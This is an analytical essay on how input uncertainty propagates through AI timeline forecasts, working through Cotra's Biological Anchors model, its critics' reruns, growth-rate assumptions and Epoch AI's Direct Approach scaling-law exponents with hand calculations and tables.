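Someone rebuilding this model could easily give F and P separate distributions and draw from them independently. Both distributions would match Cotra's exactly, but a high F would no longer come with a high P. Together, the two would contribute 1.28 times F's spread (√(1² + 0.8²)) instead of 1.8 times.

| | F and P tied | F and P drawn separately |
|---|---|---|
| F's spread counts | 1.8 times | 1.28 times |
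| Log spread of training FLOP | 4.0 OOM | 3.1 OOM |
| Width of 90% interval | 13.2 OOM | 10.3 OOM |

If the tied version is right, the interval from separate draws is too narrow by a factor of nearly 1,000 and contains the true value 80% of the time.

The report's wording suggests the tied version. Cotra describes F as affecting training computation "twice", because F also partly determines how much data the model needs, and says that a 1 OOM shift in F changes training computation by about 2 OOM. The formula gives exactly 1.8 OOM.

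Another number in the report allows a rough check. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Cotra reasoned that if so little computation were enough for a transformative model, some company would probably have built one already. Cotra therefore removed all the probability below 10²³ FLOP and a steadily shrinking share between 10²³ and 10²⁷. The Short Horizon distribution, whose median is about 10³¹ FLOP, lost about 10% of its probability. A lognormal distribution with that median would lose about 8% if its log spread were 4.0 OOM, but only 4% if it were 3.1. Losing 10% would require a log spread of about 4.5. A wider F drawn separately from P could produce the same loss, so the check is not conclusive by itself, but it is consistent with the text.

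In Cotra's Genome anchor, the number of parameters comes from the size of the human genome instead of from F. The same hand calculation then gives a log spread of only 3.0 OOM, and Cotra's distribution for this anchor is also narrower than the others. Cotra attributes this mainly to the fact that the genome's size is known, while the brain's computation is very uncertain. But if P varies independently of F here, most of the reduction comes from F entering the calculation once instead of twice.

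### If every input interval is too narrow

Suppose every spread in the hand calculation should be 1.5 times as wide (k = 1.5). The output's log spread then rises from 4.0 to 6.0 OOM, and its 90% interval widens from 13 to 20 OOM. The stated interval is therefore too narrow by nearly 7 OOM, a factor of over 4 million. This shortfall is far larger than in the earlier examples with the same k because the stated interval was already so wide.

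Most of this comes from F. The output's k is 1.41 if only F needs widening, and 1.12 if every input except F does.

A modeller who also drew F and P separately would make both mistakes. The output's k would be 1.5 × 1.29, or 1.93, and the 90% interval would contain the true value 61% of the time.

Modellers probably shouldn't use the widened interval as it stands. With the replica's figures, it runs from about 6 × 10²³ to 4 × 10⁴³ FLOP. The low end is below the compute Google used to train PaLM, which was not transformative. The inputs don't reflect such facts, so the modeller has to account for them afterwards, as Cotra did with AlphaStar. Cotra's rule would remove about 16% of the widened Short Horizon distribution, compared with 8% before the widening. Widening the distribution after cutting off its low values will put back some of the possibilities that the evidence ruled out.

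Cotra also checked the output against comparisons with animals. The framework predicts that the models of 2020 should be well short of mice in ability and only somewhat ahead of bees, which didn't seem obviously wrong. A requirement 10 OOM lower would imply that those models were already about as capable as primates or large birds. Comparisons between language models and animals are imprecise, but they do count against values at the far ends of a 20 OOM interval.

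### Comparing the centres with the reported medians

The formula also gives a middle estimate. For the Medium Horizon hypothesis, with the replica's data requirement, the logarithms are 16 for F, 4.5 for H and 13.2 for the number of data points (11.2 + 0.8 × 2.5). They add up to 33.7, which gives about 5 × 10³³ FLOP, compared with the 3 × 10³⁴ that Cotra reported.

Much of the gap could come from the data requirement. Cotra used a K of 1,700 with an α of 0.8 in a worked example about learning video games, while the replica's figures correspond to a K of about 40.

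| Hypothesis | By hand, K = 40 | By hand, K = 1,700 | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Horizon | 5 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10³² | 10³¹ |
| Genome | 9 × 10³² | 4 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10³³ |
| Medium Horizon | 5 × 10³³ | 2 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long Horizon | 5 × 10³⁶ | 2 × 10³⁸ | 10³⁸ |

Every reported median lies between the two calculations, but no single K would reproduce all of them. The three horizon classes differ only in H, whose middles are exactly 3 OOM apart, while Cotra's medians are 3.5 OOM apart. The medians in Epoch AI's summary of the same draft are 10³², 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁷, which are 2.5 OOM apart. Rounding and revisions to the draft may explain some of these differences. The medians are probably accurate only to about one OOM, which is a quarter of the hand-calculated log spread.

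*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (DeepMind, 2022) led to a larger change. It found that training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so α should be 1 instead of 0.8. In an exchange about the paper with nostalgebraist (2022), Jacob Hilton pointed out that a model 100,000 times larger than existing ones would then need ten times as much computation as Cotra had estimated (100,000^0.2 is 10). nostalgebraist explained that the discovery raised the forecast requirement, even though it made training more efficient, because Cotra's model ties the number of parameters to the brain's computation and so can't account for a smaller model doing the same job.

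A rerun of the replica with an α of 1 (standard deviation 0.1) and a data requirement of 21 trillion at one trillion parameters raised the median by about 2.5 OOM, the 5th percentile by 2 and the 95th by 3.5. The interval widened even though α was less uncertain. In the hand calculation, an α of 1 multiplies log F by 2.0 instead of 1.8, which adds more spread than the narrower α removes. If the data requirement keeps its log spread of 1.5 OOM, the calculation gives increases of 2.6, 2.1 and 3.2 OOM, respectively.

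This revision is also a small test of the original input ranges. An α of 1 is at the 84th percentile of the old distribution, and 21 trillion data points is at the 92nd. Both values are inside the old 90% intervals and both push the output up, but the output's middle moved by only 0.65 of its log spread. The wide range for F made the output range wide enough to absorb errors in the other inputs, though two revisions from one paper are little evidence of whether the ranges were calibrated.

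### Combining six anchors

The horizon classes and the Genome anchor give four estimates of training computation. Cotra added two that don't use the formula. The Lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32, which is 10²⁴ FLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds). Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000 because machines learn less efficiently than people. The Evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons, which Cotra put at 10⁴¹ FLOP (10²⁵ FLOP per second for 10¹⁶ seconds).

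| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short Horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium Horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long Horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | not estimated | 10% |

(The Lifetime median is ten times higher than the starting figures imply because Cotra had removed the low values. Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights of the short and long horizons.)

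A weight is the probability that the requirement is distributed roughly as that anchor predicts. To simulate the combination, a computer picks an anchor at random according to the weights and then draws a value from that anchor's distribution. This is a mixture, and its spread has two sources. Each anchor is uncertain, and the anchors disagree with one another. Their variances add:

total spread² = average of the anchors' own spreads² + spread between anchors²

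If each anchor's median is also its mean on the log scale, the spread between anchors depends only on the medians and weights. Leaving out the unestimated 10%, the logarithms of the medians have a weighted average of 34.6 and a standard deviation of 3.5 OOM. The total spread would be 3.5 OOM even if every anchor predicted a single number.

Suppose each anchor's own spread should be 3 OOM, but narrow inputs have reduced it to 2. The mixture's total spread should be √(3² + 3.5²), or about 4.6 OOM, but is instead √(2² + 3.5²), or about 4.0. Every anchor is 33% too narrow, while the mixture is only 13% too narrow. The 3.5 OOM spread between anchors offsets less of the narrowing as the anchors' own spreads grow.

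| Own spread, stated | Own spread, correct | Total, stated | Total, correct | Total too narrow by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 13% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 19% |
| 4 | 6 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 24% |

The last row is closest to Cotra's model. The three horizon classes have hand-calculated spreads of 4.0 OOM, and Cotra used standard deviations of about 5 for the adjustments in the Lifetime and Evolution anchors.

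The effect on the low tail is similar. Before any low values are removed, the Medium Horizon hypothesis with a log spread of 4 OOM gives a 13% chance that 10³⁰ FLOP would be enough. Widening the spread to 6 OOM raises this to 23%. The same widening raises the chance for the mixture less, from 18% to 23%, because the Lifetime and Short Horizon anchors already contribute a lot of probability below 10³⁰ FLOP.

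Combining anchors offers this protection because narrow input ranges don't change the distance between the anchors' medians. A modeller who knows that the ranges are probably too narrow can therefore partly compensate by building the estimate in several ways, provided that the methods give different results and each gets substantial weight. If Cotra had put 90% on the Medium Horizon and 5% on each of its neighbours, the spread between anchors would have been only 1.1 OOM. The mixture in the last row would then have been 32% too narrow, almost as bad as a single anchor. The weights are also judgements, and people can be overconfident about them.

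A mixture does not protect against an error that its anchors share. The three horizon classes and the Genome anchor all use the same F, and the Evolution anchor uses the same comparison between artificial networks and brains. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* assumes that a transformative model needs about a third as much computation per second as the brain, where Cotra assumed ten times as much as the brain. This difference of 1.5 OOM would lower the medians of the three horizon classes by 2.7 OOM each and those of the Genome and Evolution anchors by 1.5 OOM. The mixture's average would fall by about 2.3 OOM, but the spread between anchors would give little sign of the error.

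The 10% probability that training requires more compute than any anchor covers is a cruder safeguard. Cotra thought 25% would also be defensible, but couldn't see how to defend 50%. Cotra didn't estimate how this probability is spread over amounts of compute, so the 95th percentile of the full distribution is undefined and nobody can state a 90% interval. Leaving it undefined may be more honest than extending the Evolution anchor's upper tail until it covers everything.

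### Spreads worked back from a total

A commenter on the draft objected that Cotra had understated the uncertainty in how much computation a network needs compared with the brain. The commenter suggested a standard deviation of 3 to 5 OOM, because brains are much more interconnected than the average network of 2020. In the hand calculation, this would raise the log spread of each horizon class from 4.0 OOM to between 5.9 and 9.3 OOM.

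Cotra replied that it was easier to think about the final spread than about each input. Cotra had aimed for roughly ±5 OOM in the training requirement, on top of the uncertainty in the anchor itself, then divided this between model size and the data requirement according to which seemed more uncertain. Cotra said the division was somewhat arbitrary.

Cotra also questioned what a very wide range for a single anchor would mean, since a tiny model would put the training requirement near the Lifetime anchor and an enormous one would put it near the Evolution anchor or beyond. With a standard deviation of 4 OOM for model size, the middle of the commenter's range, 39% of the Medium Horizon distribution would lie below the Lifetime median or above the Evolution median, compared with 11% with the original spread. The wider version would therefore count much of the disagreement between anchors twice.

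If Cotra chose the total first, the widening factor k should be the one for that single judgement, not an average over the inputs. The judgement may still be too narrow. If ±5 OOM was meant as one standard deviation, which is how Cotra described the adjustments in the Lifetime and Evolution anchors, a k of 1.5 would widen it to ±7.5 OOM.

F's 80% share of the squared spread partly reflects how Cotra chose to divide the total spread among the inputs, so it is weak evidence that research on F would remove most of the uncertainty. If someone later narrows one input, the total spread also shrinks, even though some of that input's width may have been there to cover doubts about the whole formula.

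Working backwards from a target spread still requires knowing how the inputs are connected. To reach a total log spread of 4.0 OOM with the other inputs unchanged, F needs a spread of 2.0 OOM if P is tied to it and 2.8 OOM if the simulation draws P separately. A modeller who gives F a spread of 2.0 OOM but draws P separately gets a total of 3.1 OOM instead of 4.0.

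## Worked example: from a compute requirement to a date

To turn the training requirement into a date, Cotra also had to forecast how much effective compute developers could afford. That forecast depends on the rates at which affordable compute grows, which are also uncertain, but Cotra entered them as single numbers.

The resulting date is a proxy for when transformative AI will arrive. In the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), Cotra explains that it could arrive before that date if many specialised models together had the same effect, or after it if developers had the computation but lacked the data or training environments.

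### The waiting time as a quotient

Suppose effective compute starts at C₀ and grows m-fold every year. After t years it is C₀ × mᵗ. Setting this equal to the requirement R and taking logarithms gives

t = log₁₀(R ÷ C₀) ÷ log₁₀(m)

The number of years needed is the gap in orders of magnitude (OOM) divided by growth in OOM per year. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The medians of Cotra's anchors have a weighted average of 10^34.6 FLOP, so the gap was nearly 12 OOM. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, or 0.556 OOM, closing a gap of 12 OOM takes 12 ÷ 0.556 = 21.6 years.

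The waiting time is a quotient of two uncertain numbers, so the squaring rule applies to it, but the inputs are now in OOM instead of FLOP. Suppose the 90% interval for the gap is 8 to 18 OOM. The two ends differ by a factor of ten billion in FLOP, but the corresponding waiting times, 14 and 32 years, differ by a factor of 2.25.

A tenfold error in the requirement therefore moves the date by only 1.8 years, however long the wait. An error in the growth rate scales the whole wait. If growth is half as fast as assumed, a 22-year wait becomes 43 years.

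The growth rate also affects how many years the requirement's range covers. Cotra told Filan that the model's range for the requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude. Affordable compute takes 40 years to cross that range with 3.6-fold annual growth, and 22 years with tenfold growth. A forecaster who raises the growth rate will therefore get a narrower range of years without having learned anything about the requirement.

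### Growth rates entered as single numbers

The growth multiple m is the product of the yearly growth multiples for spending, FLOP per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and training run length. Cotra left out run length, which is equivalent to fixing its multiple at 1.

Forecasters often state these rates as halving or doubling times. A halving time of T years corresponds to 0.301 ÷ T OOM a year, because 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, which contributes 0.12 OOM a year. Cotra also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every 2 to 3.5 years, which contributes 0.09 to 0.15 OOM a year. Each anchor had its own fixed halving time for algorithms, so the range of 2 to 3.5 years doesn't represent uncertainty.

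The evidence for the rate of algorithmic progress was thin. The main source was a paper by Hernandez and Brown, according to the passage of Cotra's report quoted in Scott Alexander's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Hernandez and Brown retrained leading image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. An older study of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra then lengthened the halving time, reasoning that researchers can directly optimise for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model, which nobody has trained yet.

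Cotra acknowledged that algorithmic progress had received the least thought of the model's four main components and that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment. The post announcing the *Draft report on AI timelines* also warned that many input parameters "aren't pinned down well". But these warnings didn't widen the simulation's output. It used one growth path for each anchor, so nearly all the spread in its dates came from the spread in the requirement.

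In February 2022, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected that the final distribution, with a median of about 2052, didn't represent all of the uncertainty, because prices, algorithms and spending were point estimates. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made the same objection later that year, calling the model overconfident because it treated its core variables as "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time".

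Hobbhahn also reran the model with different values. The table compares these values with Cotra's and with values from 2022 forecasts by superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters' values come from Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which put them into Cotra's model and kept Cotra's compute requirement.

| | Cotra | Superforecasters | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive |
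|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of computation halves in | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Algorithms halve the computation needed in | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1 to 1.3 years |
| Model's computation relative to the brain's | 10 times | 10 times | a third | a tenth |
| Median date | about 2052 | about 2090 | about 2036 | about 2032 |

(The superforecasters' date is so late mainly because they expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years, where Cotra expected 2.5.)

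Hobbhahn's rerun changed the values but still used fixed rates, so it did not answer Hobbhahn's own objection. Its 10th and 75th percentiles were 27 years apart, compared with 53 in Cotra's version, mostly because its median was earlier. Counted from 2020, Cotra's two percentiles are 12 and 65 years away, a ratio of 5.4, and those of Hobbhahn's best guess are 5 and 32 years away, a ratio of 6.4. Hobbhahn later tried to add the missing uncertainty by judgement, which gave a personal median of about 2041.

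### Letting the growth rate vary

Suppose instead that the growth rate is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 0.32 to 0.96 OOM a year, or about 2.1-fold to 9.1-fold. The geometric mean of the endpoints is 0.554, almost the same as the fixed rate.

| Input | 90% interval | Width ratio | Width in OOM | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 8 to 18 OOM | 2.25 | 0.352 | 0.124 |
| Growth | 0.32 to 0.96 OOM a year | 3 | 0.477 | 0.228 |

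The squares add up to 0.352, whose square root is 0.593, so the waiting time has a width ratio of 3.9. Its 90% interval is 11 to 43 years, compared with 14 to 32 when growth is fixed. If the wider interval is right, the narrower one contains the true value only 67% of the time. The growth rate accounts for 65% of the uncertainty here, which a model with a fixed rate leaves out.

The tails change more. The chance of reaching the threshold within ten years is about 0.09% with fixed growth and 3% with uncertain growth.

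Both input intervals might also be too narrow. If k is 1.5 for each, the waiting time should be 8 to 60 years instead of 11 to 43. That doubles the width ratio, whereas the same k widened the training requirement by a factor of millions. Errors in the gap and the growth rate may also be correlated, since someone optimistic about AI might estimate both a small gap and fast growth. With a correlation of −0.5, the original interval of 11 to 43 years becomes 9 to 50.

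An interval of 8 to 18 OOM is much narrower than Cotra's own distribution for the requirement, however, and this changes how much the fixed rates matter. The hand calculation for the combined anchors gave a total spread of about 5.3 OOM. If the gap is normally distributed around 11.6 OOM with that spread, its 90% interval is 3 to 20 OOM. (A lognormal distribution would be a poor choice here, because the requirement could turn out to be below what developers can already afford, which makes the gap negative.)

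| Growth per year | 90% interval for the wait | Chance of 10 years or less |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold, fixed | 5 to 37 years | 13% |
| 2.1-fold to 9.1-fold | 5 to 46 years | 16% |
| 10.7-fold, fixed | 3 to 20 years | 40% |

Letting the rate vary adds about nine years to the late end of the interval and almost nothing to the early end. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report* expected the distribution to get "much wider", which seems too strong for uncertainty of this size. The requirement was already so uncertain that including uncertainty in the rates adds relatively little to the total. Shifting the central estimate of the growth rate changes the chance of an early date far more than letting the rate vary does, as the last row shows.

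### Assumed and observed growth

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the 10.7-fold figure for observed growth in effective compute, using Epoch AI's data and projections. It puts the growth Cotra assumed at 3.6-fold.

| | Assumed | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 2.8-fold (0.44 OOM) | 3.6-fold (0.56 OOM) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold (0.11 OOM) | 3.0-fold (0.48 OOM) |
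| Effective compute | 3.6-fold (0.56 OOM) | 10.7-fold (1.03 OOM) |
| Years to cross 12 OOM | 22 | 12 |

(The 2.8 is the assumed total divided by 1.3. It is a coincidence that 3.6 appears in both columns.)

If the gap was 12 OOM, the observed growth of 1.03 OOM a year implies a wait of about 12 years. That is outside the fixed-rate interval of 14 to 32 years but inside the interval of 11 to 43 years, which allows for uncertain growth. This success is weaker than it looks, because the observed growth is slightly above the growth interval's upper end of 0.96 OOM a year. The output interval still contains 12 years because it also allows for an uncertain gap. The true gap is unknown, so the 12-year wait is hypothetical.

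About three quarters of the difference in growth comes from algorithms. A threefold gain each year means that the computation needed halves in less than eight months, faster than any value in the comparison of Cotra, the superforecasters and Hobbhahn. An uncertainty range covering every estimate in that row, from 1 to 3.5 years, would therefore also have missed the actual value. Alexander's explanation is that algorithms improve at very different speeds on different tasks. By 2020, researchers had already found the simple improvements for matching AlexNet, an easy task, while many remained to be found at the frontier. Cotra's adjustment for narrow benchmarks went in the wrong direction.

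Alexander also points out that the smaller errors happened to be in the same direction. Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone shortens the wait from 22 years to 13, and also correcting the one for growth in computation shortens it to 12.

These figures are less settled than they look in the table. Alexander took them from John Crox's 2025 update of the Takeoff Speeds model. That model is Tom Davidson's extension of Biological Anchors, in which AI speeds up AI research. Crox's summary puts observed growth at about 12-fold a year, because it uses 4- to 5-fold for training computation instead of 3.6-fold. The difference hardly matters, since growth of 12-fold a year covers 12 OOM in 11 years.

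The two accounts differ more about the growth rates assumed in the older models. Crox gives 2.5-fold a year for the original Takeoff Speeds model. At that rate, crossing 12 OOM would take 30 years, compared with 22 years at 3.6-fold. Part of the reason for the difference may be that neither model used a constant rate. Cotra's rates from 2025 onwards, as Hadshar lists them, add up to 0.33 to 0.39 OOM a year, or 2.1- to 2.5-fold, because Cotra expected spending to grow more slowly after the first billion-dollar training run. A constant 3.6-fold rate would put the median near 2042, several years earlier than Cotra's.

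Alexander writes that the Takeoff Speeds model gives a date of 2030 with the observed growth rates, but Crox reports that updating the growth rates alone moved the date of full economic automation from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from lowering the compute requirement. Crox judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the requirement by 3.7 orders of magnitude. Updating only the requirement moved the date to 2032.

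We therefore can't tell from a surprising date which input was wrong. A wait of 12 years could come from a gap of 12 OOM with 10.7-fold growth or a gap of 6.5 OOM with 3.6-fold growth. Alexander's conclusion that misjudging one parameter can ruin a forecast is right when the forecast is a quotient and its growth rate is badly wrong, but an error in the compute requirement could have done similar damage.

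### Lasting errors and yearly noise

A modeller who treats growth as uncertain must also decide how often the simulation draws a growth rate. It can draw one rate per run and apply it to every year, or draw a new rate each year. The two methods can give very different intervals even when they use the same distribution.

Suppose the gap is exactly 12 OOM and growth has a 90% interval of 0.32 to 0.96 OOM a year. If each run draws one growth rate and keeps it, the wait is 12.5 to 37.5 years. If each run draws a new rate every year, the wait is only about 18 to 23 years, because fast years offset slow ones. If the gap is also uncertain, from 8 to 18 OOM, yearly draws give 13 to 31 years. A fixed growth rate would give almost the same range, so a modeller who uses yearly draws could give growth a wide distribution and barely widen the forecast.

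Total growth in OOM is the sum of the growth in each year. If the average rate is wrong by 0.2 OOM per year, the same error applies to every year, and after 20 years the total is wrong by 20 × 0.2 = 4 OOM. If each year instead has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2 OOM, the total has a standard deviation of √20 × 0.2 ≈ 0.9 OOM. The years here correspond to the factors in a product, and a mistaken growth rate accumulates like a bias shared by all of them.

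Real growth rates lie between these cases because they persist for a few years and then change. The table shows the typical error after 20 years, again assuming a standard deviation of 0.2 OOM a year.

| A draw of the growth rate lasts | Error in total growth | Error in the date at 0.556 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.9 OOM | 1.6 years |
| 5 years | 2 OOM | 3.6 years |
| 20 years | 4 OOM | 7.2 years |

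Cotra's error about algorithms came from generalising from one benchmark, so the passage of time alone would not have corrected it.

The components of growth can also share errors. Growth in OOM is the sum of its components, so if their errors are independent, their spreads in OOM a year combine by adding squares, without first taking logarithms of the rates. If growth in computation and growth from algorithms are each uncertain by ±0.2 OOM a year, their sum is uncertain by ±0.28 OOM a year if the errors are independent and ±0.4 if they rise and fall together.

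There is reason to expect growth in computation and growth in algorithmic efficiency to move together. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats algorithmic progress as coming from experiments, which need computation. In its model, halving the growth of computation also halves the growth of algorithmic efficiency. This result assumes that researchers, human or AI, can't make up for a shortage of computation. When the model includes a contribution from human labour, halving the growth of computation slows overall progress by about 45% instead of 50%.

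They forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI agents can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes people. They used OpenAI's projections of its own spending, under which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. On the old trend, agents would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2029, but with the slowdown they would reach it in 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require remains to be made when growth slows.

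Suppose effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year for eight years, after which its growth in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year halves. Closing a compute gap of 12 OOM then takes 15 years instead of 12, and closing a gap of 18 OOM takes 27 years instead of 17. A slowdown would therefore delay the late end of a date interval much more than the early end.

### Growth that speeds up and slows down

A modeller who replaced Cotra's 3.6-fold with a fixed 10.7-fold would have a better estimate but would still be ignoring the uncertainty around it. Epoch AI's 80% interval for algorithmic progress runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in computation, it gives 1.0 to 2.4 OOM a year, so crossing 12 OOM would take between 5 and 12 years. That range reflects only the uncertainty about algorithms.

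Rates can also change over time. According to a passage of Cotra's report quoted in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, FLOP per dollar doubled every one to two years until the mid-2000s, but only every three to four years from about 2008 to 2018. The growth rate therefore fell from 0.15–0.30 OOM a year to 0.08–0.10.

Alexander counts two breaks in AI's own trends, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024. A model that fixes growth at its recent average gives such changes no probability.

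Forecasters can misjudge the direction of change even a few months ahead. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* revises an earlier forecast for AI progress in 2026 from a bit slower than in 2025 to "a decent amount faster". One reason was that more useful AI systems speed up AI research. If this feedback is strong, fast growth leads to faster growth, and errors in the growth rate last longer and grow instead of averaging out. The date interval should then extend further towards early dates, while a possible slowdown in spending extends it towards late ones.

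### The aggressive and conservative settings

Cotra tested the growth rates another way, by rerunning the whole model once with aggressive values for its inputs and once with conservative ones.

| Setting | Median date | Chance by 2036 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | about 2040 | 45% | 90% |
| Best guess | about 2050 | 18% | 80% |
| Conservative | about 2090 | 2% | 60% |

The years 2040 and 2090 are medians from two versions of the model, and each has a wide distribution around it, so the range between them understates the model's uncertainty about the date. In the best-guess version alone, 18% of the probability falls before 2036 and 20% after 2100. At least 38% therefore lies outside the range from 2040 to 2090, far more than the 10% that a 90% interval would leave out.

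The range is better read as how far the median could reasonably move, and even then it has no stated probability. If the errors are independent, setting every input to its extreme at once makes the range too wide, as multiplying all the ends together does. In the example with two uncertain inputs, this would give 8 to 56 years instead of 11 to 43. But the range can still be too narrow if the individual extremes are set too cautiously. In August 2022, less than two years after publishing the draft, Cotra moved the median to 2040, the early end of the range. Crox's update put full automation around 2030, ten years before the range begins.

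Hadshar made a similar calculation with the superforecasters' inputs, which gave medians from about 2065 to after 2100. The aggressive and conservative values there are the ends of 90% confidence intervals for the group's median forecast. Such an interval shows how precisely about 30 forecasters pin down the typical forecast of people like them, and it can be narrow even if each of them is very unsure. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of how many FLOP a dollar bought was already outside the interval for 2024. This doesn't show that the individual forecasters were overconfident, but it does show that the interval was a poor guide to the quantity itself. (The forecasters had to predict retail prices, while large companies pay two to three times less, which makes the comparison with Cotra's values imprecise.)

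In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the model but still found it useful for bounding timelines. Bounding a date is less ambitious than predicting it, but it relies on the ends of the distribution, which missing uncertainty distorts most. Cotra's best-guess inputs gave only an 8% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2030.

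The modeller can still use the three settings to produce an interval by giving each one a probability and mixing them, as Cotra did with the anchors. With weights of 25%, 50% and 25%, the chance of a date by 2036 rises from 18% to 21%, and the chance of a date after 2100 rises from 20% to 22.5%. Each setting keeps its growth rates for the whole run, so any error in the rates persists in the mixture. The changes are small, again because most of the interval's width already comes from the compute requirement. The mixture also can't account for growth faster than the aggressive setting allows, so the modeller has to choose that setting as carefully as the upper end of any other interval.

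## Worked example: uncertain exponents and simulations with many inputs

Cotra used ranges for the compute requirement but fixed the growth rates. The Direct Approach, Epoch AI's 2023 model, samples both. Some of its inputs are exponents. The squaring rule assumes that every exponent is known exactly, so uncertain exponents need a separate calculation.

### From a judge to a compute requirement

The Direct Approach assumes that AI will be transformative once it can write scientific papers that a human judge can't tell from a scientist's. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains this as a game in which a judge reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until they are 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. The judge needs more tokens when the model is better.

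That number depends on the model's loss, L, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, E, because text isn't fully predictable. The difference, L − E, is the reducible loss. In natural-log units, it is also the average evidence that each token of human text provides against the model having written it. To go from even odds to 90% certainty, an ideal judge has to reach odds of 9 to 1. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so the judge needs about 2.2 ÷ (L − E) tokens.

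Epoch AI's 80% interval for the number of tokens that must fool a human judge was 2,000 to 222,000, with a middle of 21,000. A human judge needs more text than an ideal judge, by a slowdown factor with a median of 53. The middle value therefore becomes about 400 tokens for an ideal judge, which corresponds to a reducible loss of 0.0055. That is less than a hundredth of the reducible loss of a typical model in the experiments behind the forecast.

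Those experiments come from DeepMind's 2022 paper on training data, known as the Chinchilla study after the model it produced. They led to this scaling law:

L = E + A·N^−α + B·D^−β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Epoch AI's central values are A = 306, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. (DeepMind's value for A was 406, which would raise the compute requirement by a factor of 2.3.)

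### Why the exponents matter so much

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so compute is 6 × N × D. A developer can reach a given reducible loss, R, with a large model and little data or with a small model and a lot of data. Increasing N by 1% costs as much as increasing D by 1%. In the cheapest combination, both must therefore reduce the loss equally:

α·A·N^−α = β·B·D^−β

The two terms add up to R, so each is a fixed share of it: A·N^−α is β ÷ (α + β) of R, and B·D^−β is the rest. If R falls, N must grow as R^(−1/α) and D as R^(−1/β). Multiplying the two gives

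compute ∝ R^−(1/α + 1/β) = R^−(α + β)/(αβ)

Epoch AI gave each exponent a standard deviation of 0.05. The table shows what a tenfold cut in reducible loss requires when both exponents are at their central values and when both are one standard deviation away.

| α | β | Power | Compute needed for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.23 | 7.8 | 63 million times as much |
| 0.34 | 0.28 | 6.5 | 3.3 million times as much |
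| 0.39 | 0.33 | 5.6 | 390,000 times as much |

For a tenfold cut, the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 160. For a hundredfold cut, the difference would be a factor of 25,000, because an error in the exponent compounds with each tenfold step. An error in an ordinary multiplier stays the same size however far the forecast extrapolates.

Comparing the inputs requires multiplying each one's spread by its effect on the logarithm of compute. This multiplier is the power, 6.5, for each of the two judge inputs, 1/α for A, and 1/β for B. For α it is log₁₀(N) ÷ α and for β it is log₁₀(D) ÷ β, using the values at the requirement, where N is about 10¹⁵ and D about 2 × 10¹⁸.

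| Input | Spread | Multiplier | Spread × multiplier, in OOM | Share of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that must fool a human | 0.80 OOM | 6.5 | 5.2 | 42% |
| Slowdown factor | 0.71 OOM | 6.5 | 4.6 | 33% |
| β | 0.05 | 65 | 3.3 | 17% |
| α | 0.05 | 44 | 2.2 | 8% |
| A | 0.035 OOM | 2.9 | 0.10 | under 0.1% |
| B | 0.026 OOM | 3.6 | 0.09 | under 0.1% |

The total log spread is 8.0 OOM, which makes the 90% interval 26 OOM wide. The two judge inputs alone would have a combined spread of only 1.07 OOM, but raising them to the power of 6.5 increases it to 7.0 OOM.

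If Epoch AI's ranges for A and B were ten times too narrow, correcting them would add 0.4 OOM to the width of the output's 90% interval. If its ranges for α and β were only 1.5 times too narrow, correcting them would add 3.7 OOM.

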